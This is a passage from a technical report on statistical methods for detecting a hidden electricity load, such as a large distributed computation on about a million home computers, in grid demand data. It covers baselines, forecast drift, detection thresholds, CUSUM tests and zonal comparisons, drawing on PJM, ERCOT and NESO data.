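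ISO New England also ran the frozen models with average weather from the previous ten years. This is a form of weather normalization, which estimates demand in different periods under the same weather so that they can be compared. This run gives a steadier picture of the underlying trend, but the run with observed weather is better for finding a load in a particular week.

PJM uses weather normalization to separate trends in heating and cooling from mild or harsh years. PJM's *2025 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2025) measures weather in degree-days, which add up how far each day's temperature is below a threshold for heating or above one for cooling. The model divides each period's degree-days by those of 2016, then recalculates past use as if every year had had 2016's weather. Suppose, for example, that a month had 1,200 heating degree-days, the same month of 2016 had 1,000, and electric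 heating drew an average of 12,000 MW. Ignoring the smaller effect of the month before, normalized heating load would be

12,000 × 1,000 / 1,200 = 10,000 MW

If normalized heating load was 9,800 MW a year earlier, the remaining 200 MW is growth that weather does not explain.

For seasonal peaks, PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) uses the median peak from its model runs. According to *2026 PJM Long Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026), the runs cover 403 weather scenarios from 1994 to 2024, and the model uses data from January 2016 to August 2025. The data behind the 2026 edition would therefore already include a computing load that started in 2024. PJM refits the model for each annual forecast, so this baseline too absorbs lasting loads, though over years instead of weeks. An older edition can serve as a frozen baseline. PJM's *Load Forecast Development Process* page offers earlier reports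 for download, along with the latest model's coefficients and residuals and a set of weather-normalized peaks.

The accuracy of normalization depends on the model's estimate of how demand responds to temperature. The energy company GridBeyond reports that PJM had expected summer 2025 demand to peak at about 154,000 MW under normal conditions, but a June heat wave pushed it above 161,000 MW. At PJM's earlier estimate of 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit, 2.7 degrees of extra heat would account for the 7,000 MW difference. But if the per-degree estimate were wrong by 5 percent, the normalized peak would be off by 350 MW, more than the million computers draw.

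### Errors over a season, a year and four years

The table compares several peak forecasts with the result. As before, a positive residual means that demand exceeded the forecast.

| Peak | Forecast (MW) | Result (MW) | Residual (MW) | Residual as % of result | Weather-corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, winter 2024–25, seasonal forecast | 77,883 | 80,376 | +2,493 | 3.1 | No |
| Texas, summer 2026 to end of July, seasonal forecast | about 92,200 | 91,134 | about −1,070 | 1.2 | No |
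| PJM, summer 2025, forecast from January 2025 | about 154,000 | over 161,000 | over +7,000 | over 4.3 | No |
| Britain, 2025–26, one year ahead | 46,000 | 46,400 | +400 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Britain, 2025–26, four years ahead | 44,700 | 46,400 | +1,700 | 3.7 | Yes |

The winter figures for Texas come from a review by Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the state's grid. The winter peak was 2,493 MW above the forecast for typical load and 10,834 MW below the forecast for extreme load, so the two forecasts were about 13,300 MW apart. For summer 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Texas grid operators project confidence despite expectation to break energy demand records* (2026) gives the forecast that officials presented on June 2, and ERCOT (2026) gives the preliminary peak. Each result comes from a single extreme hour, so these results show how large an error weather can cause when nobody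 corrects for it.

The British figures come closer to measuring drift. NESO forecasts peak national demand so that the government can decide how much generating capacity to buy. It judges the forecast against Average Cold Spell demand, which is the peak adjusted to standard cold weather, and excludes the effect of small wind farms. The 0.9 and 3.7 percent are therefore errors in one weather-corrected peak, not averages over all hours of the year, and could be too high or too low for a summer night.

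Both British forecasts were too low. Using the four-year-old forecast as a frozen baseline would have left 1,700 MW of demand unexplained at the 2025–26 peak. Ordinary growth that forecasters underestimated in 2021–22 would have produced the same gap, so the figure alone does not indicate a hidden load. NESO's forecasters had already tried to allow for expected growth. A baseline that assumed no change since 2021–22 could have done better or worse, depending on whether the expected changes canceled out.

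The change has been larger in PJM's territory, where the ten-year forecast of summer peak growth rose from 0.3 percent a year in the 2021 forecast to 3.6 percent in the 2026 forecast. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, cites this increase to show the effect of data centers. If the peak grew at the newer rate, a baseline that assumed the older one would be 3.3 percent too low after one year, or about 5,000 MW on a peak of 154,000 MW. Chernyakhovskiy, a grid planner at a US national laboratory, argued in a June 2026 talk, *Load Forecasting for a Structurally Uncertain Grid*, that precision about weather is false precision when the baseline is inaccurate.

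### What makes a frozen baseline drift

Small generators are one of the largest sources of drift that operators have measured. When NESO set transmission charges for 2025–26, it assumed that generators on local networks would export 7.4 GW during the three half-hours of highest demand, but they exported 10 GW. A baseline using the same assumption would have been 2.6 GW too high in those half-hours, enough to hide almost nine times the load of the million computers.

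Generation can also grow more slowly than planners expect, which has the opposite effect. ERCOT's *SAWG presentation to WMS* (2026) lowered the expected contribution of rooftop solar because customers were installing panels more slowly and ERCOT expected less output from them. If panels produce less than the baseline assumes, net demand exceeds the baseline around midday and looks like new consumption. Net demand should still match the baseline after sunset, so this gap is easier to distinguish from computers that run all night.

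Economic forecasts can move a baseline by several hundred megawatts in a year. Between its 2025 and 2026 editions, PJM cut its forecast for the summer 2026 peak, about 154,000 MW, by 0.5 percent (about 770 MW) because of the economic outlook and by 0.1 percent (about 150 MW) because of electric cars, according to GridBeyond. These figures are forecast revisions rather than measurements of what customers did, so the true drift could be larger or smaller. Tighter vetting of data centers and other large loads cut the forecast by another 0.7 percent.

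Past economic data change too. Opheim explains that revisions to employment figures in Texas caused enough trouble that ERCOT replaced the economic variables in its long-term model with the number of premises it serves. Use per customer had been falling, which Opheim attributes to energy efficiency, changed behavior and small generators, among other reasons. A baseline that scaled demand with the number of customers would miss this decline and be too high.

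Electric cars and heat pumps draw power mostly at particular hours, so an error in forecasting either changes the shape of the baseline as well as its level. NESO now forecasts slower adoption of electric cars after studying more detailed sales data. It also replaced its assumed daily patterns of heat-pump use with real-world data, which led to substantial changes, and built a new model for air conditioning, which is growing fast in British homes.

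Habits changed by an event can keep affecting demand after the event ends. NESO says British demand is still lower than before the war in Ukraine raised energy prices. In early 2021, nearly a year after the first lockdowns, PJM's *Estimated Impact of COVID-19 on Daily Peak and Energy* estimated that weekday peaks were still reduced by about 1 percent. PJM thought that a weaker economy was lowering demand while customers' greater sensitivity to weather partly offset the reduction, and it offered the estimates as "a guide not a rule". PJM was therefore unsure about an effect about five times as large as the million computers' share of its peak.

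The "miscellaneous" category in PJM's model deserves particular suspicion. It covers all household electricity use that the model does not assign to named appliances such as refrigerators, televisions and water heaters. The *2025 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* says this category rose from about a fifth of homes' non-weather-sensitive use in 1998 to about half. Home computers are not among the named appliances, so a large computation spread across homes would probably show up as further growth in miscellaneous use. A planner would have little reason to question this, because the category has been growing for decades.

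A searcher can compromise between a fixed baseline and one that follows demand by keeping the relationship between weather and load fixed while adding updated records of solar installations, electric-car registrations and economic output. These inputs reduce drift without using recent load. The estimate of miscellaneous household use should stay at its old value, because updating it from household consumption could add the hidden load to the baseline.

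### Which baseline suits which load

For a load that starts or stops suddenly, the operator's current model is a good enough baseline, provided that the searcher reruns it with recorded weather. In the first few days after the change, the model absorbs only part of the load, and drift is negligible. If the model absorbs 10 percent of the remaining error each day, the average residual over the first week is still about 75 percent of the load. A frozen baseline would leave the whole load in the residual, but the residual would also include any drift since the baseline's training data ended.

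Once a constant load has run for a month or more, a frozen baseline with observed weather is the better choice. Its data should end shortly before the load's suspected start, to minimize drift. If nobody knows the start date, the searcher can try several end dates. The residual from a sudden load should appear at the same time in each version, while the residual from slow drift should grow gradually from each version's end date.

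A load that runs on a fixed nightly schedule is best measured against a frozen baseline with a separate model for each hour. Electric cars charging overnight are the load most likely to be confused with it, but new registrations give a rough idea of how much demand they add. For a load that runs irregularly, a backcast works well, because the model has no regular pattern to absorb and the residual can return to normal whenever the load stops. Cryptocurrency miners and other customers who respond to prices also run irregularly, so the searcher would have to compare the residuals with prices and recorded demand reductions to tell them apart.

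Slow growth remains the hardest pattern to detect, because only a frozen baseline can reveal it, and a frozen baseline also accumulates drift. NESO's errors of 400 MW after one year and 1,700 MW after four both work out at roughly 1.1 to 1.2 MW a day, but they describe a single winter peak, so the usual rate could be quite different. If the drift is 1.1 to 1.2 MW a day, a load growing by 5 MW a day would steadily outgrow it, but computing load growing by 0.8 MW a day would not, and waiting another year would not make it any easier to find.

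## Calculating the smallest load that can be detected

After choosing a baseline, a searcher needs a rule for deciding when a residual is too large to blame on ordinary error. The simplest rule is to set an alarm line in megawatts and treat any residual above it as a possible hidden load. Ordinary error can push the residual above the line when no hidden load is running (a false alarm) or keep it below the line when one is (a miss). Raising the line reduces false alarms but increases misses.

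The smallest detectable load is the load that a test would find with a stated probability, at a stated rate of false alarms. Suppose the searcher accepts a false alarm in 1 percent of tests and a miss in 10 percent. On a bell curve, 1 percent of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the alarm line belongs at 2.33 standard deviations. A load exactly as large as the alarm line would still escape half the time, because ordinary error is as likely to be negative as positive. To escape only 10 percent of the time, the load has to be another 1.28 standard deviations larger:

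smallest detectable load = (2.33 + 1.28) × standard error = 3.61 × standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation of whatever figure the searcher tests, such as the residual for one half-hour or the average residual for a year. The searcher chooses the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. Rates of 5 percent and 20 percent give a multiplier of 2.49, while rates of 0.1 percent and 1 percent give 5.42.

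### One half-hour in Britain and one hour in PJM

NESO's mean absolute error for the year to March 2026 was 682 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 1.25 times that, or about 855 MW. The smallest load a searcher could detect from a single half-hour is therefore 3.61 standard deviations, or about 3.1 GW.

*Market Monitor Report* (2026), by Monitoring Analytics, the company that oversees PJM's markets, gives PJM's total load for July 2026 as 81,942 GWh. Averaged over the month's 744 hours, that is 110.1 GW, slightly more than August's 108 GW. Smoker and Kimmel reported a 1.60 percent error for July, which is about 1,760 MW at that average load. The smallest detectable load for one hour is therefore about 8.0 GW.

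| | Britain, one half-hour | PJM, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average demand | 26.4 GW | 110.1 GW |
| Mean absolute error | 682 MW | 1,760 MW |
| Standard deviation | 855 MW | 2,200 MW |
| Alarm line | 1,990 MW | 5,130 MW |
| Smallest detectable load | 3,090 MW | 7,950 MW |
| The same as a share of demand | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| Chance of an alarm with 300 MW running | 2.4% | 1.4% |

The last row shows that one reading is little help in detecting the million home computers. The test gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and in PJM's case the computers raise the chance of an alarm to only 1.4 percent.

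### How far the bell curve can be trusted

Two steps in this calculation assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve. One is multiplying the mean absolute error by 1.25 to estimate the standard deviation, which is fairly accurate. In the German data from 2016 to 2019, the mean absolute error of 1,776 MW gives an estimate of 2,220 MW. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* reports an actual standard deviation of 2,150 MW, about 3 percent lower.

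The other step is setting the alarm line, which depends on how often large errors occur. Hodge, Lew and Milligan (2013), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting Error Distributions and Implications for Renewable Integration Studies*, tested a year of day-ahead errors in California and New York against a bell curve and rejected it for both. Most errors were smaller than a bell curve predicts, but the extreme ones were larger. The standard deviation of California's errors in 2010 was 851 MW on average demand of 26.2 GW, almost the same as Britain's today, and California's largest errors were about 4 GW in each direction.

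New York had the heavier tails. If its errors followed Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, with the tail weight that Hodge and colleagues measured, about 1.5 percent of them would lie above the line at 2.33 standard deviations, instead of 1 percent. The line would have to move to about 2.6 standard deviations to restore the 1 percent rate. A searcher with several years of residuals can avoid the problem by ranking them and setting the line at the value that 1 percent of them exceeded.

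New York's forecasts also had an average error of 447 MW, two thirds of the standard deviation. Anyone searching for a load would have to subtract this known bias before testing, as with the German forecasts.

### Averaging over many days

Averaging over several days cancels part of the ordinary forecast error but does not reduce the effect of a steady load. If daily errors were independent, the standard error of a *T*-day average would be *s* / √*T*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the daily errors. However, daily errors are autocorrelated, so each additional day adds less information than it would if they were independent.

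A simple model of this repetition uses one number, *r*, for the correlation between one day's error and the next. Errors two days apart then have a correlation of *r*², errors three days apart *r*³, and so on. Each day has neighbors on both sides, so over a long period the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

Dividing the number of days by this factor gives the effective number of independent days:

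T(1 − r) / (1 + r)

If *r* is 0.5, the factor is 3, so 90 days of data are equivalent to 30 independent days, and a year is equivalent to 122. The formula is an approximation for long periods. For a single day it gives a third of an independent day, and for one week it overstates the standard error by about 11 percent.

The formula works better with daily averages than with hourly readings. An hourly error may resemble the errors one hour, one day and one week earlier, and one correlation cannot describe all three. SBW Consulting's *Uncertainty Approaches and Analyses for Regression Models and ECAM* (2017), written for a US federal power agency, warns against applying this kind of correction to hourly data.

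Suppose a British searcher has a baseline with *s* = 500 MW and *r* = 0.5. Both values are assumptions, but 500 MW is plausible. If British errors within a day correlate at about 0.6, as PJM's seem to, a half-hourly standard deviation of 855 MW becomes about 670 MW for the daily average. Rerunning the model with recorded weather would reduce that to about 470 MW if errors in the weather forecasts caused half of the variance. A 90-day average then has a standard error of 500 / √30 = 91 MW, and the smallest detectable load is 3.61 × 91, or about 330 MW. Averaging over a full year would lower it to about 160 MW, so the million computers would be easy to find.

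### Adding drift

These figures leave out the drift that builds up against a frozen baseline. A searcher can subtract drift of a known size, but an uncertainty remains about how much there was. Call the standard deviation of that uncertainty *d*. It affects every day in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce it. Random error and drift are independent sources of error, so their variances add:

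smallest detectable load = 3.61 × √[s²(1 + r) / ((1 − r)T) + d²]

With *d* = 250 MW, also an assumption, the calculation for 90 days is

3.61 × √(500² / 30 + 250²) = 3.61 × √(8,333 + 62,500) = 3.61 × 266 ≈ 960 MW

Drift has almost tripled the threshold. Daily errors now contribute only 12 percent of the variance under the square root, and more data can reduce only that part.

| Days of data | Smallest detectable load without drift (MW) | With *d* = 250 MW (MW) |
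|---|---|---|
| 30 | 570 | 1,070 |
| 90 | 330 | 960 |
| 180 | 230 | 930 |
| 365 | 160 | 920 |
| 730 | 120 | 910 |
| No limit | 0 | 900 |

After 12 days, drift and random error contribute equally to the variance. Extending the search from 90 days to a year lowers the detection threshold by 40 MW, and more data cannot bring it below 3.61 × 250 MW, or about 900 MW.

The million computers would then probably go unnoticed. The alarm line for a 90-day average is 2.33 × 266 = 620 MW, and a 300 MW load would push the average above it about 12 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent without drift. To detect 300 MW at the chosen error rates with a full year of data, the searcher would need to know the drift to within about 70 MW, or 0.3 percent of average British demand.

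#### How realistic the drift assumption is

*Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* gives the average signed error of the German forecasts for each year, which allows a rough check on *d*. Measured load exceeded the forecast by an average of 1,555 MW in 2016, 447 MW in 2017, 299 MW in 2018 and 1,223 MW in 2019. The standard deviation of these four averages is about 600 MW. Random error alone would have produced only about 150 MW, assuming the same correlations of 0.6 within a day and 0.5 between days, so most of the variation came from errors that averaging over a year did not remove.

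The German variation is about 1.1 percent of average load. The same share of British demand would be about 280 MW, close to the assumed 250 MW. But the German figure comes from a small sample, four years of published day-ahead forecasts, rather than from a frozen baseline. The bias might be smaller with a carefully maintained baseline, and would probably be larger with one that was several years old.

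A fixed *d* also simplifies how uncertainty about drift changes over time. It suits a baseline frozen well before the load began, or one that was off from the start, for example because its estimate of how demand responds to heat was wrong. With a fresh baseline and a known start date, the uncertainty might instead begin near zero and reach 250 MW only after a year. If it grew in proportion to time, the smallest detectable load would fall to about 400 MW after three months, then rise to 920 MW by the end of the year. The best time to test would then be at about three months, and waiting longer would make detection harder.

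#### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The most favorable case is *r* = 0, where errors on different days are independent. Sevlian, Patel and Rajagopal (2014), in *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model*, found nearly independent errors in day-ahead forecasts for groups of Californian electricity customers. For groups of more than 500, the errors were also close to bell-shaped. But these were small local loads, and the model used consumption on previous days as an input, so a lasting load would have become part of the forecast.

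| Assumptions | 90 days (MW) | 365 days (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 500 MW, *r* = 0.5, *d* = 250 MW | 960 | 920 |
| Daily errors half as large (*s* = 250 MW) | 920 | 910 |
| Daily errors twice as large (*s* = 1,000 MW) | 1,120 | 960 |
| Independent days (*r* = 0) | 920 | 910 |
| Strong autocorrelation (*r* = 0.8) | 1,070 | 950 |
| No drift (*d* = 0) | 330 | 160 |
| Less drift (*d* = 100 MW) | 490 | 400 |
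| More drift (*d* = 500 MW) | 1,830 | 1,810 |

Better forecasting models reduce *s*, but halving *s* lowers the 90-day threshold by only 40 MW. Reducing the drift uncertainty from 250 to 100 MW lowers it by 470 MW. A searcher with a limited budget should therefore spend it on records of solar panels, electric cars and other known changes in demand rather than on a more accurate weather model.

If *s* and *d* were the same shares of demand in PJM as in the British example, the 90-day threshold there would be roughly 4.0 GW, or 3.6 percent of 110.1 GW. Data for individual zones can lower the threshold for a load concentrated in one zone, because there is less noise in that zone than across the whole system.

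### When nobody knows the start date

The averaging formula holds only if the searcher compares the right days with the baseline. If a load began 20 days ago, a 90-day average would include 70 days without it and reduce its apparent size by more than three quarters. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by keeping a running total of the evidence for a load and restarting it whenever it falls to zero.

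Each day the searcher adds the new residual to the total and subtracts a fixed allowance *k*. If the result is negative, the total returns to zero. The test gives an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + residual − k)

Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, that among charts with the same average time between false alarms, the one that detects a given shift fastest has an allowance of half that shift. A smaller allowance suits smaller shifts but makes the test slower to react to large ones.

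For a target load of 500 MW, *k* is 250 MW. The table uses a limit of 2,500 MW and invented residuals, and the load starts on day 3.

| Day | Residual (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +300 | 50 |
| 2 | −400 | 0 |
| 3 (load starts) | +900 | 650 |
| 4 | +200 | 600 |
| 5 | +1,100 | 1,450 |
| 6 | +600 | 1,800 |
| 7 | +300 | 1,850 |
| 8 | +1,000 | 2,600 (alarm) |

The test also suggests when the load began. The total was last at zero on day 2, so day 3 is the natural estimate.

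This example is somewhat lucky. A 500 MW load raises the total by an average of 250 MW a day, so reaching 2,500 MW usually takes about ten days. Without a load, the allowance pulls the total back toward zero. If daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 MW, a false alarm occurs about once in 930 days on average. In its documentation, the statistics company SAS calls the average number of readings before an alarm the average run length. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift, but raising *h* lengthens it in both cases.

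These figures don't hold when errors are autocorrelated, because several warm days in a row can raise the running total just as a load would. The searcher can correct for this by subtracting *r* times the previous day's residual from each new one before adding it to the total. When *r* is 0.5, this removes the predictable part of the error and reduces the daily standard deviation from 500 to 433 MW, but it also halves a steady load's daily contribution to the total, from 500 to 250 MW. With *k* and *h* reset to keep one false alarm in about 930 days, detection takes roughly 25 days instead of 10.

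Drift causes more trouble. If the baseline is 250 MW too low and no hidden load is running, the average residual equals the allowance, *k*, so the total no longer tends to fall back to zero. False alarms would then come about every 38 days instead of every 930, even with independent daily errors. The searcher can raise *k* above any plausible drift, but the test will then usually miss loads smaller than *k*. CUSUM is therefore best at finding sudden loads much larger than the drift.

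The test also needs a baseline forecast that isn't updated. If the forecast corrected 10 percent of its error each day, the residual from a 500 MW load would exceed the allowance for only seven days. Without random errors, the running total would then peak at about 860 MW, far below the limit.

### Testing many days and zones

A 1 percent false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Someone who tests every day for a year should expect three or four false alarms, and someone who tests each of PJM's ten forecasting zones every day for a year should expect 36 or 37. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all the tests at about 1 percent, they can divide 1 percent by the number of tests and use the result as the false-alarm rate for each test, which is called the Bonferroni correction. This raises both the alarm line and the multiplier.

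| Search | Number of tests | Expected false alarms at 1% per test | Multiplier for 1% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 0.01 | 3.61 |
| Ten zones, once | 10 | 0.1 | 4.37 |
| One region, daily for a year | 365 | 3.65 | 5.32 |
| Ten zones, daily for a year | 3,650 | 36.5 | 5.83 |

The threshold rises much more slowly than the number of tests. Going from one test to 3,650 raises the multiplier by 61 percent. The correction for multiple tests is also stricter than necessary when false alarms tend to occur together. For example, a heat wave that causes a false alarm in one zone often causes another in a neighboring zone or on the following day.

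The larger danger is that the correction relies on the far end of the bell curve, where real errors depart from it most. Someone testing all 17,520 half-hours of British data for the year to March 2026 would have needed an alarm threshold of about 4.2 GW. If errors followed a bell curve, the chance of any ordinary error crossing that threshold during the year would be 1 percent. The error NESO recorded on March 29 was 5.5 GW, well above it. Averages over weeks or months are less affected, because one extreme half-hour changes them little.

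Testing again on new data seems an easier way to reduce false alarms. If the first 90-day average gives an alarm, the searcher can wait another 90 days and require a second one. If the errors were independent, both tests would give false alarms only once in 10,000 tries. But drift makes the errors related, since a baseline that was too low in the first period will probably still be too low in the second. A better second test compares the suspected load with other evidence, such as its daily shape or location.

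A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if hidden loads are rare. Suppose that one in a hundred tested periods contains a load of exactly the smallest detectable size. In 10,000 tests, 100 periods would contain a load, and 90 of these would give an alarm. The other 9,900 would give 99 false alarms, so slightly more than half of all alarms would be false.

### The same problem in building energy savings

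Engineers who verify energy savings have the same problem, except that they look for a drop in energy use instead of a rise. After a building gets new equipment, they fit a model to its earlier energy use and weather. They use this frozen baseline to predict energy use from the later weather, then subtract measured use to estimate the saving. A hidden load would in effect appear as a negative saving.

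Guideline 14, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, is a standard method for estimating how uncertain such savings are. SBW Consulting gives its formula for errors with autocorrelation:

uncertainty / saving = t × (1.26 × CV / F) × √[(n / n′)(1 + 2 / n′) / m]

Here *t* sets the confidence level, *CV* is the model's typical error divided by average energy use, and *F* is the saving as a fraction of baseline use. The baseline has *n* readings, equivalent to *n*′ = *n*(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) independent readings, and *m* is the number of readings after the change. The correlation ρ plays the same role as *r*. The printed 2014 edition swaps the numerator and denominator in an equation for ρ, which ASHRAE (2019) corrected in an errata sheet.

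Multiplying both sides by the size of the saving turns the formula into megawatts:

uncertainty = t × 1.26 × s × √[(1 + r) / ((1 − r)T) × (1 + 2 / n′)]

This is the averaging formula without drift, with two additions: the factor of 1.26 and the last bracket. They allow for uncertainty in the baseline itself, whose coefficients are estimated from a limited number of noisy days. As SBW Consulting points out, an error in a coefficient affects every later prediction in the same way. It therefore behaves like a small amount of drift. The factor of 1.26 comes from numerical trials and is too crude for very short or long periods. Sun and Baltazar replace it with a factor that grows with the length of the test, from about 1.11 at three months to 1.39 at a year.

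The table applies each method to the British example, with a one-year baseline of daily readings and the same multiplier of 3.61 in place of *t*.

| Method | 90 days (MW) | 365 days (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging formula without drift | 330 | 160 |
| Guideline 14 | 420 | 210 |
| Sun and Baltazar's refinement | 370 | 230 |
| Averaging formula with *d* = 250 MW | 960 | 920 |

Guideline 14 raises the 90-day figure by 27 percent, but it has no term for changes in demand after the baseline period. That omission is more reasonable for a building, where an engineer can ask whether the owner added a floor or replaced the machines, than for Britain, where nobody can ask every customer about such changes.

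The guideline also requires less certainty than a search for hidden loads. Its limit on uncertainty is half the saving at 68 percent confidence, so the saving must be at least about twice its standard error. In a search at the 1 and 10 percent error rates, the load must be at least 3.61 times its standard error.

Tests of the guideline have given conflicting results on whether its uncertainty estimates are too large or too small. SBW Consulting found that its correction for autocorrelation may considerably overstate the effect of autocorrelation in daily data. Shonder and Im (2012), in *Bayesian analysis of savings from retrofit projects*, also obtained a narrower range than the simplified formula when they modeled the autocorrelation directly. But Touzani, Granderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Methods to Assess the Uncertainty in Estimated Energy Savings*, tested four baseline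 models with data from 69 commercial buildings and found that the standard methods tended to understate the uncertainty, especially with hourly models. Their test was broader than SBW Consulting's, which used three artificial data sets and one real one.

If the correction overstates autocorrelation, the grid calculation changes little, because even fully independent days would lower the 90-day threshold only from 960 to 920 MW. Understating the uncertainty would matter more, because it would cause extra false alarms. A searcher can check for this by drawing random blocks of consecutive days from old residuals, joining them into artificial 90-day periods, and counting how many cross the alarm line. The blocks preserve how errors carry over from one day to the next, but they contain only the kinds of drift that occurred in the years sampled.

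## Narrowing the search by place, time of day and billing records

If the 90-day threshold were the same share of demand as in the British example, it would be about 3.6 GW on a grid with an average load of 100 GW. The million home computers draw far less, 300 MW, or 0.3 percent of that load. In a single zone with an average load of 3 GW, the same 300 MW would be 10 percent of demand. Zonal data therefore look far more promising, although the larger percentage errors in small areas partly offset this advantage.

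### How forecast errors change with size

A single home is hard to forecast because nobody knows when its occupants will turn on the oven. Across a thousand homes, such surprises largely cancel. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, measured this effect with a year of hourly readings from more than 180,000 homes in northern California. They drew random groups ranging from one home to more than 100,000, with fifty groups of each size, and forecast the load of each group. The errors followed a simple curve:

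error = √(a / W + b)

Here *W* is the group's average load in kilowatts, and the error is the standard deviation of the forecast errors as a percentage of that load. For day-ahead forecasts, *a* was 3,562 and *b* was 41.9. The last two rows of the table extend the curve far beyond the groups that Sevlian and Rajagopal tested.

| Group | Average load | Day-ahead error |
|---|---|---|
| One home | 1 kW | 60% |
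| About 80 homes | 85 kW | 9.2% |
| About 1,000 homes | 1 MW | 6.7% |
| About 100,000 homes | 100 MW | 6.5% |
| A zone | 3 GW | 6.5% |
| A large grid | 100 GW | 6.5% |

The first term under the square root comes from errors that differ from home to home. Quadrupling the number of homes only doubles the sum of these errors, which halves it as a percentage of load. The second term comes from errors that all homes share, such as those caused by an unexpectedly hot afternoon. These grow in proportion to the load, so adding homes doesn't reduce them as a percentage of it. The two terms are equal at 85 kW, and above about 1 MW the curve is almost flat.

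The 6.5 percent floor is much higher than grid operators' errors because Sevlian and Rajagopal applied one standard model to every group. They note that forecasters who tune a model to one area do far better. The floor also depends on how far ahead the forecast is made. With another of their models, it rose from 1.3 percent for forecasts one hour ahead to 10.9 percent for those four hours ahead.

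Even the crude day-ahead model would make a zonal search worthwhile. An error of 6.47 percent on a zone's demand of 3 GW is 194 MW, so with a threshold of 3.61 standard deviations, the smallest load detectable in a single hour is about 700 MW. The smallest detectable load is 7.2 GW on a 100 GW grid whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 percent.

A 3 GW zone is probably harder to forecast, in percentage terms, than the whole grid, because it covers less ground and its weather errors offset each other less. The curve implies that it should be no harder, but Sevlian and Rajagopal drew their groups at random from the same territory, so large and small groups covered about the same ground. When they divided the homes into coastal and inland groups, the one-hour-ahead error floor of their most accurate model was slightly higher, as expected, at 1.39 percent on the coast and 1.31 percent inland,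 compared with 1.19 percent for all the homes together.

### Weather errors that zones share

How much larger a zone's percentage error is depends on how closely the zones' errors move together. Suppose a 100 GW grid consists of 20 zones of 5 GW, all with the same percentage error, and that the errors of any two zones have a correlation of *c*. The grid's percentage error, as a fraction of one zone's, is then

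√(c + (1 − c) / 20)

As in the scaling law, the shared part of the error stays while the independent part shrinks as more zones are averaged. If the zones' errors were unrelated, averaging would cut the grid's error to 22 percent of one zone's. With a correlation of 0.6, it cuts the error only to √0.62, or 79 percent. Dividing the grid into thousands of zones would not bring the figure below 77 percent.

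The 0.6 is an assumption, but a value between 0 and 1 fits PJM's large forecast errors in July 2026. Some of those errors came from heat across the whole grid, and others came from weather in only the east or only the west.

This correlation makes it easier to find a load that sits in one zone. If the zones share most of the grid's known error, one zone's percentage error can be only 1 / 0.79 = 1.27 times the grid's. The 90-day threshold in a 5 GW zone would then be 3.63 percent × 1.27 × 5,000 MW, or about 230 MW. If the zones' errors were independent, each zone's percentage error would have to be 4.5 times the grid's to produce the same total, and the threshold would be about 810 MW.

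A searcher who doesn't know which zone to examine has to test all 20. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1 percent raises the multiplier from 3.61 to 4.57 and the threshold to about 290 MW. The million computers would draw just enough power to be detected if they were all in one zone.

The detection threshold rises quickly as the load spreads across more zones. If the computers were divided equally between two zones, and the searcher knew which two, their total load would have to reach about 410 MW to be detected. The total would have to reach 950 MW with five zones and 1,850 MW with ten. With all 20 zones, the search is the same as checking the grid total, which has a threshold of 3.6 GW.

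These figures also assume, optimistically, that uncertainty about drift shrinks along with the zone. A new factory that draws 100 MW adds 0.1 percent to the grid's demand but 2 percent to a 5 GW zone's, and a customer of that size can appear within months. The problem is worst where large customers cluster, as data centers do in northern Virginia. But a zone has few customers that large, so a searcher can list them and subtract their known consumption.

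### Comparing zones with each other

Zones share much of their weather error, so subtracting the other zones' average residual from a zone's own residual can remove part of that error. The table uses invented residuals for four equal-sized zones on a hot day.

| Zone | No hidden load (MW) | 300 MW in zone A (MW) | 75 MW in every zone (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +150 | +450 | +225 |
| B | +130 | +130 | +205 |
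| C | +170 | +170 | +245 |
| D | +150 | +150 | +225 |
| A minus the average of B, C and D | 0 | +300 | 0 |

Heat raised demand by a similar amount in all four zones, so the subtraction removes its effect and leaves the 300 MW of computing load in zone A. If the same 300 MW is split evenly, with 75 MW in each zone, the subtraction removes the computing load along with the effect of the heat.

On the grid with 20 zones and a correlation of 0.6 between their forecast errors, subtracting the average error of the other 19 zones from one zone's error makes the standard error 35 percent smaller. This lowers the detection threshold from 230 MW to about 150 MW, or to about 190 MW if the searcher has to test every zone.

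| Correlation between zones | Grid's percentage error relative to one zone's | Threshold in one 5 GW zone (MW) | Threshold after subtracting the other zones' average (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 810 | 830 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 310 | 270 |
| 0.6 | 79% | 230 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 190 | 60 |

With independent errors, the comparison slightly raises the threshold, because it removes nothing from the zone's error and adds a little of everyone else's.

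A million ordinary homes would probably be spread much like the population, which is close to the worst case for this method. Searching smaller areas does not make such a load easier to detect. If PJM's 67 million people live 2.5 to a home, one home in 27 would have a computer. A local line that serves 1,000 homes like those in California carries about 1,050 kilowatts on average. Its 37 computers would add 11 kilowatts, while the day-ahead forecast error has a standard deviation of about 70 kilowatts. Sevlian and colleagues used the same scaling curve in work on detecting power outages on local lines, but an outage removes all the load behind a switch at once, while the computers would add only about 1 percent to the line's load.

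Comparing a grid with its neighbor could reveal a computing load spread evenly across the grid, as long as the neighbor has no such load. The two grids would need similar weather and similar growth in their economies and solar capacity, or the searcher would mistake a difference in growth for computing.

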